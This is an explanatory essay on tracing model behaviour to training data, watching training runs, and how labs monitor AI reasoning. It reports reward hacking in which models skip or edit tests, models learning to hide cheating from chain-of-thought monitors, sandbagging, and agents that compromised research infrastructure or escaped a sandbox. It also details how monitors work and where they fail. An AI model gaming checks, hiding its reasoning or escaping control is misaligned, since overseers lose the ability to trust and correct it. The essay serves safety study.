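The Gemini team had to guess which prompts mattered and retrain the model for every guess. A more direct approach is to ask how an answer would change if one training example had been missing. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that finding out by retraining is usually infeasible, since each example would need its own training run. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

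influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, q is the answer to be explained, and L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the training example influenced the weights, and ∇L(q) describes how sensitive the answer is to each weight. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change, and so how strongly the rest of the data constrain each weight. H⁻¹ reduces the example's effect on strongly constrained weights and increases its effect on weakly constrained ones. A positive result means that the model would have given q a lower probability without z.

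Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient for the answer is (2, 1). Training example A has gradient (1, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 1). If we ignore the curvature matrix H, A scores 2 and B scores 1. Now suppose the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. A's influence is then 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5, and B's is 1 × 1 / 0.5 = 2. B now has more influence because the other training data constrains the second weight only weakly.

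H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would have a billion billion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations, the crudest of which leaves H out. Even the approximations require a gradient for every training example they score. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which is rare for neural networks. And if two training runs on the same data give somewhat different models, the effect of removing one example is hard to define.

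In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked three approximations against retrained models. They chose properties they could remove from a corpus, such as the use of "himself" or "herself", or facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another without the relevant sentences, to confirm that the first had learned the property from those sentences. Then they tested whether the influence scores identified those sentences. On average the top-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property, and the results varied with the method and the property. The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text, and the researchers scored a sample of about 5 million sentences to save computation.

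Larger models have not given clearly better results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30 to 55% of the time. In another study, an ordinary keyword search was better at finding the text that stated a fact. The influence rankings may still be right, because the text that states a fact may not be the text that taught it to the model. Only retraining can settle the question, and the retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

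### Tracing outputs to text

Another tool, which needs less computation, searches a model's training data for the words in its answers. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes this system for the Allen Institute's models, which searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of their training text in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the data, keeps those with the rarest combinations of words, and shows up to ten documents for each. For example, when a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open the web pages containing the same phrase and judge whether to trust them.

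Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the same fact from many other pages that word it differently. The tool also needs the complete training data, which few companies publish. It would not help with the owl experiment, since the word "owl" appears nowhere in the numbers.

Other tools compare the model's internal activity before and after training, then search for training examples that push it in the same direction as the change. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used this method on OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, to study a harmful behaviour, roughly a tendency to comply with bad requests when something else in the prompt is distracting. It traced the behaviour to contaminated preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers used in post-training. As with Gemini, correcting the examples worked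 better than deleting them. Switching the labels on the suspect pairs, so that the model learned to prefer the other answer, reduced the behaviour by 78%, while removing the pairs reduced it by 63%.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the same method did not make a model less sycophantic, even after removing 60,000 examples. The method may have picked the wrong examples, but the study suggests that many examples each contributed a little. If so, a list of the responsible examples would be too long to be useful.

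### What a reader can still catch

Reading training data works much better when the harm is visible in the text. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful examples. They removed examples according to influence scores and retrained the models. A simple score for how harmful each example looks, which a person could give without access to the model's weights, also identified examples that mattered. Readers can also recognise answers on a sensitive subject, as the Gemini team did with dates, and have someone write better ones.

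Finding nothing wrong in a teacher model's answers doesn't establish that they are free of its traits. It is more useful to know which model wrote each answer, so that someone can test that model for the trait. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* supports this approach, reporting that removing the contributions of the problematic source models reduced the harmful behaviour by 85%, more than either treatment of individual examples. However, quality filters for web text don't record whether a model wrote a page, or which one, and records for human data are also unreliable because some contractors secretly paste in a chatbot's answers.

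## Who watches a training run

Developers can also look for problems while a model is training. Pretraining a large language model takes weeks or months, and few companies publish what happens during that time. Meta did for OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the run, and Meta released the logbook in which its engineers recorded problems and how they responded.

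### The OPT-175B logbook

The OPT-175B training run lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022 and used 992 graphics processors (GPUs). Engineers took turns on call to keep it going. Their logbook has 114 pages, according to *opt 175b*, a web page about the run.

Much of their work was dealing with broken hardware. At least 35 times, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the system also restarted itself more than 70 times, which brings the total to about five restarts every three days. According to the web page, the job was running for an estimated 52 to 59% of the time. The true share is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that the GPUs always worked at the maximum speed Zhang and colleagues give.

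A broken machine stops the job, so nobody can miss it. Sometimes, though, the job kept running while the loss climbed instead of falling. Engineers call this divergence, and several other numbers help them to recognise it:

| Signal | What it measures | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | The length of the gradient, and so how strongly a batch pushes on the weights | A sudden jump |
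| Activation norm | The size of the numbers in the network's last layer | A spike, or growth that doesn't stop |
| Loss scalar | A multiplier that keeps tiny gradients from rounding to zero | A fall towards zero |

The training program limits the first of these automatically. If the gradient *g* is longer than a limit *c*, the program shrinks it:

clipped gradient = g × c / |g|

With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 5 keeps its direction but shrinks to length 1. Early in the run the engineers lowered the limit to 0.3, which made training more stable.

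When the loss diverged, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate (the step size). They noticed that divergence tended to coincide with a collapsing loss scalar and a spike in the activations, so they picked restart points where the scalar was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank. They also tried a simpler optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes), but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the loss scalar sometimes rescued the run, but not always.

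None of these signals shows what the model was learning from its text, but they did affect which text it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of the Pile, the hand-assembled corpus, partly because they tended to cause gradient spikes in a model with 1.3 billion weights.

### Why reading the batch doesn't explain a spike

Google's PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion weights, had about 20 spikes in its loss during training. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on training efficiency, reports that the developers went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the data that had set off the spike. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that the spikes occurred even though gradient clipping was on throughout.

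Bad text in the batches can't have caused PaLM's loss spikes on its own. When the developers trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, the loss did not spike.

A model with one weight illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the best value of the weight *w* is 0 and the loss is ½hw², where *h* is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises on either side. The gradient is hw, so with step size η, one step gives

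new w = w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

If η is 0.1 and *h* is 15, each step multiplies *w* by −0.5, and the error shrinks. If *h* is 25, each step multiplies *w* by −1.5, so *w* goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25, and the loss more than doubles each time. The error grows when ηh exceeds 2.

In a real network the curvature depends on the current weights, so the same batch can be harmless at one checkpoint and cause a loss spike at another. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a network with two weights whose loss rises tenfold within two steps, then settles once the weights reach a flatter region. It is not yet known whether spikes in large runs work this way.

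Common optimizers divide each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If gradients suddenly grow, this average lags behind and the steps are too large until it catches up. *COPUS* gives this explanation for the spikes its developers saw whenever they increased the batch size.

To reproduce a spike, an engineer needs the batch, the weights and the optimizer's running averages. One batch for OPT-175B had about two million tokens, which would take more than two and a half weeks to read full-time, and the reader might find nothing wrong.

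Still, some text does make spikes more likely. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that batches where spikes occurred often contained long repetitions of the same few tokens. The same repetition could set off a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or stop doing so after the data was reshuffled. OLMo 2's developers removed documents with 32 or more repeats in a row and had the training program ignore any such sequences that remained, which reduced the spikes but didn't end them.

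Skipping data may not solve the problem either. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that skipping the high-loss batches only postponed the spikes in a model with 162 million weights. The model was tiny compared with PaLM, but the result fits the view that a batch can trigger a spike when a model is already unstable.

### Changes too small to see on a loss curve

Engineers notice spikes in the loss curve because they are large. But a model can learn something important while the curve looks ordinary, because each point averages the loss over a huge number of tokens.

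*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) examines how induction heads form during training. An induction head is a small part of a language model that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it before will follow again. If a story has mentioned "Hjalmar Brun" once, the head makes "Brun" more likely after the next "Hjalmar". These heads form during a short period early in training, when the loss curve has a visible bump. The bump alone shows only that something changed, so to connect it to induction heads, the researchers scored individual heads at different stages of training on how well they matched repeated text.

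Repeated words and names occur in nearly all text, so this ability affects the average a lot. Olsson and colleagues point out that many interesting abilities, such as arithmetic, would be microscopic on the same curve. In an invented example, 1% of the tokens are digits that complete a sum. At first the model guesses among ten digits, which gives a loss of ln 10 = 2.30. Later it gives the right digit a probability of 90%, for a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11.

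| Tokens | Share | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits that complete a sum | 1% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| All others | 99% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average | 100% | 2.003 | 1.981 |

The model has learned to add, and the average loss has fallen by about 1%. If this happens over several thousand steps, the drop will look like part of the general decline. If the loss on the other tokens rises by 0.022 over the same period, the loss curve will be flat. If sums made up only one token in 10,000, the average would fall by only 0.0002.

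A developer can plot a separate curve for arithmetic, but only if they think to measure it. Saved checkpoints let researchers go back and test for an ability that nobody was tracking during the run. With 360 evenly spaced checkpoints, they could date its appearance to within about 0.3% of the run.

### Faults found in published training records

*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes the training of K2, an open model with 65 billion weights. Its developers saved frequent checkpoints, partly so that they would lose little work each time they had to restart. Hardware broke almost every week, and the failure of one of their 480 GPUs stopped the whole job.

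Complete logbooks like Meta's are rare, according to *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), a paper on a family of open models. Some projects now publish other kinds of records. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* link experiments to a public discussion, the training charts and a browser for the data. In one experiment, the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens, grew out of control late in the cooldown, the stage when the learning rate falls. The developers found that z-loss, a small extra penalty, could limit the growth. A loss curve may not show this kind of drift at all, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

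The loss curve did expose a data fault in Mellum2, another recent language model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 brief, regularly spaced dips in the loss in each phase of training. The developers attribute the dips to duplicates. Their software had sorted the data by a hash of each sample's text, so identical samples landed in the same position in each of the 16 parts of a phase. The loss presumably dipped because the model was predicting text it had already seen. Someone reading a random selection of the data would probably have missed these duplicates, as with the repeated pages in FineWeb. By the time the developers found the duplicates, removing them from the prepared data would have been difficult, so they left them in and continued training.

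A record of the finished model's training can also omit many of the problems. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose largest member has 375 billion weights. When its training went wrong, the developers returned to an earlier checkpoint and discarded everything after it. The discarded branches contained 69% of the spikes in the first phase and 35% in the second, so a chart of only the surviving segments would have left these out. The developers also found that the gradient norm was a useful warning sign only in the last ten steps before a spike, which gives an on-call engineer very little time to react.

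### Agents that run and monitor experiments

Software now handles some of the response to spikes. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, describes a system that detects a spike, cancels that update and mixes the same data back into later batches at random, so no engineer has to choose a checkpoint. The system's developers report that test results improved steadily while it was in use, which is more evidence that the data was usually harmless.

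AI agents now do broader parts of the job at the largest companies, though most of the figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday. Monitoring runs was among the uses that had grown most since January.

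The agents still needed a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI calls the measurements preliminary. The company says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July, they used that authority to temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, a problem that the loss alone would not have revealed.

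Anthropic published its own figures the same month, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company's model Claude "leads" 26% of the measured research and development work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, AL4, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

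Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Such records may show who did a task, but they are weaker evidence of how closely anyone supervised it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that the industry has no standard method.

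METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since reviewed some of the evidence for Anthropic's claims. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

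### Whether human review keeps pace

As agents produce more, people have more to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a whole process gains when only one part of it becomes faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

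Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the part that was sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose writing code takes 60% of the time and reviewing it takes 40%. If writing becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 1 / (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2 times faster, and review takes 87% of the remaining time. Speeding up the process further requires shortening the review.

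*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

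| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total tripled, these shares imply that about nine times as many pull requests went without human review. People commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before because there were more reviewers. But the typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

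The code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. A bug in training software may be especially hard to notice, because the run can continue and the loss can keep falling even if the model ends up slightly worse than it should be.

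Anthropic reports that people read a much smaller share of its agents' work. About 30,000 agents were active at any time in August on its most-used internal platform. One automated monitor checks every action before it is taken, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. Another monitor reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people see roughly one in every one to two million transcripts. Software ranked those 50 cases as the most urgent, so they can't be used to estimate how often it misses something.

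### What people learn by checking

There is a strong case that automated checking widens oversight. Meta's engineers could follow a few numbers in shifts, whereas a program can examine every step of a run and respond within the ten steps of warning that a gradient norm provides. No company could hire enough people to read every action of 30,000 agents before it takes effect. At the company He and colleagues studied, many changes that had no human reviewer still got an automated review.

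The argument against automating these checks is that people lose the understanding they used to gain from doing them. Meta's engineers discovered the link between the loss scalar, the activations and divergence because they had to rescue the run themselves. A team that adopts an automatic skip-and-retry system can finish training without asking why its model was unstable. Code review, as He and colleagues note, also spreads knowledge through a team, and a count of reverted changes doesn't measure that. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now come to the sessions where colleagues help with failing experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. This saves time, but experienced engineers probably also learned about recurring faults in those sessions.

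Automated checkers can also share the weaknesses of what they check. If one copy of a model writes training code and another reviews it, both may miss the same mistake, much as contractors who consult the same chatbot make the same bad judgements.

The case for automation is stronger for faults that people already understand, such as a dead GPU, than for events that nobody has explained. Software that looks for upward spikes would have ignored the dips in Mellum2's loss, and the developers found the duplicates because someone wondered why the dips were so regular. A company could keep some of that curiosity by having engineers investigate a few randomly chosen incidents every week, including ones the software has already resolved.

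## Reward graders that saw the model's reasoning by mistake

Nobody can read a model's attempts before reinforcement learning starts, because the model writes them during the run. The model also changes as it trains, so a sample of attempts from the first week may be a poor guide to those from the fourth. And there is far too much text for people to read. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, makes a rough guess in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that one recent OpenAI run may have involved ten trillion tokens, which would take one person 250,000 years to read.

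### Reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grader instead of doing what the designers wanted. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues compare this to Hanoi in 1902, when the government paid citizens for every rat tail they handed in and people began to farm rats. A reward hack resembles a shortcut in labelled data, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs, but the model finds the flaw by trial and error, and training then makes it exploit the flaw more often.

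The study, which OpenAI published in March 2025, followed the company's most advanced model at the time while it trained on programming tasks. The model had to add functions to a program so that it passed automatic tests. It found two hacks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests.

Like other reasoning models, this one wrote out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before acting. The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the attempts during training and flag any that looked like hacking. They compared two versions of this monitor, one that saw only the model's actions and final output and one that also saw its reasoning.

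| Measure | Actions and output only | Reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Share of early exits caught | 40% | 93% |
| Share of skipped tests caught | 80% | 97% |
| Share of both hacks caught | 60% | 95% |
| Share of flags that were one of these two hacks | 81% | 77% |

Out of 1,000 hacked attempts, the first version would miss about 400 and the second about 50. Both versions looked for any kind of cheating, and some of the other flags were for different hacks, so the second version's lower figure in the last row doesn't mean that it raised more false alarms.

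The researchers could calculate these shares only because both hacks left recognisable code that they could later find with a text search. Nobody knows how many hacks without such code the monitor missed. The monitor did catch some hacks that worked on only a few tasks, including one in which the model recovered the reference solution from a file that the developers had forgotten to remove.

People could find the most widespread hacks without the monitor. Baker and colleagues noticed the early exits at the same time as the monitor flagged them, and they think they would soon have noticed the skipped tests too, because even a small sample of attempts would have included some. Both hacks quickly became rare after the researchers fixed the bugs behind them. The monitor was more useful for hacks that a small sample would miss.

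### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

If a monitor can recognise an intention to cheat, it seems natural to lower the reward whenever it does. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose an attempt earns a reward of 1 for passing the tests, and the developer changes the rule so that it must also avoid setting off the monitor:

| Attempt | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|
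| Genuine solution | 1 | 1 |
| Hack that the reasoning describes | 1 | 0 |
| Hack that the reasoning doesn't mention | 1 | 1 |

The new rule discourages the second kind of attempt, but the third still gets as much reward as a genuine solution and is often easier to produce.

Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced model. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to, and counted an attempt as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. Without a penalty, the model cheated more and more, and by halfway through training a monitor that read only its reasoning caught almost all of the cheating. With the penalty, the model produced more genuine solutions and cheated less, though still fairly often, and by the same point the monitor caught almost none of it. In one attempt, the model considered sensible ways to fix the program in its reasoning, then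 changed a test so that it would always pass.

This monitor couldn't see the model's actions, and editing a test is simple enough to do without writing about it first. Baker and colleagues note that more complex hacks may be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a penalty can make reasoning misleading than of how often this would happen in practice. It also shows why the problem would be hard to notice. The researchers knew about the remaining cheating because they had designed the tasks so they could count it, but in an ordinary run they would have seen better solutions and fewer flags.

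They recommend not putting strong pressure on the reasoning, even if the resulting model is slightly less capable or costs more to run. They also point out that fixing only the bugs a monitor flags creates a weaker form of pressure, because training continues to reward the hacks the monitor misses. They had found no evidence that this had made their models' reasoning less useful.

### Graders with access to the reasoning

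OpenAI adopted this recommendation as an aim. According to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the company tries to avoid strong direct pressure on chains of thought and regularly measures monitorability. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some aspect of a model's behaviour from its reasoning or other internal information.

OpenAI mistakenly trained several models with graders that could see the models' reasoning. The graders were language models that read and scored transcripts of attempts. OpenAI discovered the error after it built software to detect such cases and scanned the records of earlier runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. The error also affected GPT-5.4 Instant. The software should now catch similar mistakes before they reach a released model.

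Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* traces three incidents through the company's own documents, including Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Models | Share of attempts with exposed reasoning | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% | A technical error |
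| Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01%, mostly near the end of training | An earlier technical error |
| Opus 4 | No figure | Apparently, unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |

In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, partly because the models seemed willing to describe their intention to misbehave. OpenAI's later disclosure shows that outsiders can't reliably tell from this impression how a company trained a model.

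People could have found the larger errors by reading a small sample of the graders' inputs. Redwood Research suggests that 100 random inputs would probably have been enough to find Anthropic's 8% error. The chance that none of the 100 would show it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. For OpenAI's 1.5% error, 200 inputs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one case. Anthropic's earlier error was much rarer, so finding it this way would have taken at least 30,000 inputs.

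The reader also has to know that the grader shouldn't see the reasoning, since otherwise a complete transcript looks normal. A computer can check more directly by changing only the reasoning in an attempt and seeing whether the score changes. Redwood Research thinks a process that reliably caught faulty tasks would have taken Anthropic a couple of person-weeks to set up, though this is an outsider's estimate.

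### What OpenAI's evidence can't exclude

OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading probably did not substantially affect monitorability. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measurable difference in their scores. It also reported that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

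Some of the tests behind the monitorability score change a prompt, for example by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. The model attempts each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. If it is wrong 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and a good monitor should detect the hint's influence in the reasoning. But if the hint has no effect and the model is wrong half the time anyway, chance alone will typically produce a difference of about 0.13 in either direction.

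Guan and colleagues found that such noise had misled them on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Monitorability had appeared to drop late in a training run because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, which left the monitor almost nothing to detect. They corrected their method and no longer report a score for that part of the run. A test like this can measure monitorability only for behaviour that the model shows during the test.

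Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion, but its review describes a kind of damage that both measurements could miss. Suppose the reasoning mentions a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader gives those attempts a lower score. As a share of all attempts, that is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.) In a run with a million attempts, the grader would see the reasoning in 15,000 and penalise 15. Over the run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without losing it. The rest of its reasoning would be the same as before, so the monitorability score wouldn't change.

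Even fifteen penalties in a million could matter, because reinforcement learning runs are very large. Redwood Research points out that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of attempts even if neither sees the reasoning, so OpenAI's comparison could easily miss a 1% effect. If access to the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, and the run had ten trillion tokens (OpenAI keeps the true size of its runs secret), those scores would cover 1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more than almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages monitorability has used.

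OpenAI had also run its own experiments, all but one of which involved more affected attempts than any of the released models. It tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and found that this much training was not enough to change them. Redwood Research considers this evidence compelling for those properties, but rare remarks about a model's goals might change at a different rate.

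OpenAI's staff told the reviewer they thought the scenario was unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons. They may have read enough attempts to rule it out. Someone who read 3,000 random attempts would have a 95% chance of seeing a remark that appears in 0.1% of all attempts. The sample would need to come from early in the run, before the model had learned to leave the remark out.

Redwood Research estimates about a 3% chance that the grading suppressed such remarks, and says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. These are personal judgements, but the evidence makes a large effect unlikely. Even if the grading did suppress such remarks, a monitor would probably still notice if the model tried to do something harmful. The main loss would be evidence about the model's goals, and a later model trained on its outputs might pick up the same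 habits.

The same review warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, because training can affect reasoning in other ways. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, and pressure on a model's answers can also affect its reasoning. A member of Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mostly because of this kind of indirect pressure rather than the accidents.

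OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. The answers made the conclusion easier to check, but accepting it still requires some trust in OpenAI. Redwood's review says that the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had reported only favourable results.

### Monitoring every token

Software now does most of the reading. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes how the company greatly expanded its monitoring. In July, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Before then, OpenAI had mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

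The new system starts with classifiers that examine the model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the software pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detects a problem.

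OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For its newer model Astra, the monitoring also covers every other use with tools.

The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so the company-wide increase is unknown. For example, if the system covered half of the computing that OpenAI uses to run models, it would add 10% to that total.

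This is expensive, but it covers far more than people could. OpenAI's post doesn't give the share of misbehaviour the system catches or the number of false alarms, so it is hard to judge how well the money is spent.

### A model whose reasoning reveals less

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Its documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability from earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information.

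The worst results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to avoid detection, so they show what it can do more than what it normally does. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks.

These two findings are hard to separate. If the flagging software relied partly on the reasoning, Astra might have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better at staying within its permissions, so some of the improvement is probably real. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to examine a model that don't depend on its chain of thought. The classifiers in the August system are one such method, because they use the model's internal activity.

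The decrease may continue. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that this kind of monitoring was becoming less effective (Fortune, 2026). Baker and colleagues had warned in 2025 that models that do more computation per token might need to write down less of their reasoning. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which runs text through the same layers several times. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would take the idea further, until people could not follow the reasoning at all. They worried mainly about this precedent, and not necessarily about how the design affected Astra's own reasoning.

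### Safety cases before training continues

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, while a model is still training.

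The guidelines include both manual and automated review of training tasks, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Graders should penalise attempts to exploit the tests but should not see the model's reasoning. Developers should also store transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident.

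*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review procedure. Another team member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the software pauses the run automatically. This is stricter than the August arrangement, under which people had to pause it themselves.

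The required dissent is a good idea, because the team that wants to continue a run is badly placed to find the flaws in its own argument. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says researchers can't yet write full and correct arguments of this kind, called safety cases, for frontier AI, and don't even know how to specify the main claim.

Some parts of a case are much easier to check than others. A developer can test whether a grader sees the reasoning by altering the reasoning and scoring the attempt again. Showing that a monitor will catch most misbehaviour is harder, because the developer can measure this only for kinds of misbehaviour it already knows about.

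By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Two weeks later, its leaders proposed shared limits on AI capabilities, and the conditions for passing the first limit focused on monitorability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce them. Outsiders would also need to run the same tests on every company's models. Guan and colleagues have published most of OpenAI's monitorability test sets for this purpose, but left out some that rely on private or restricted data.

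## Auditing a finished model for a hidden objective

People can also examine a model after training. An alignment audit is a search for aims or habits that the developers didn't intend. Asking the model about its aims isn't enough, because training can teach it to deny them. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of whether auditors can succeed anyway. One group trained a model to pursue a secret aim, and four teams tried to find out what it was.

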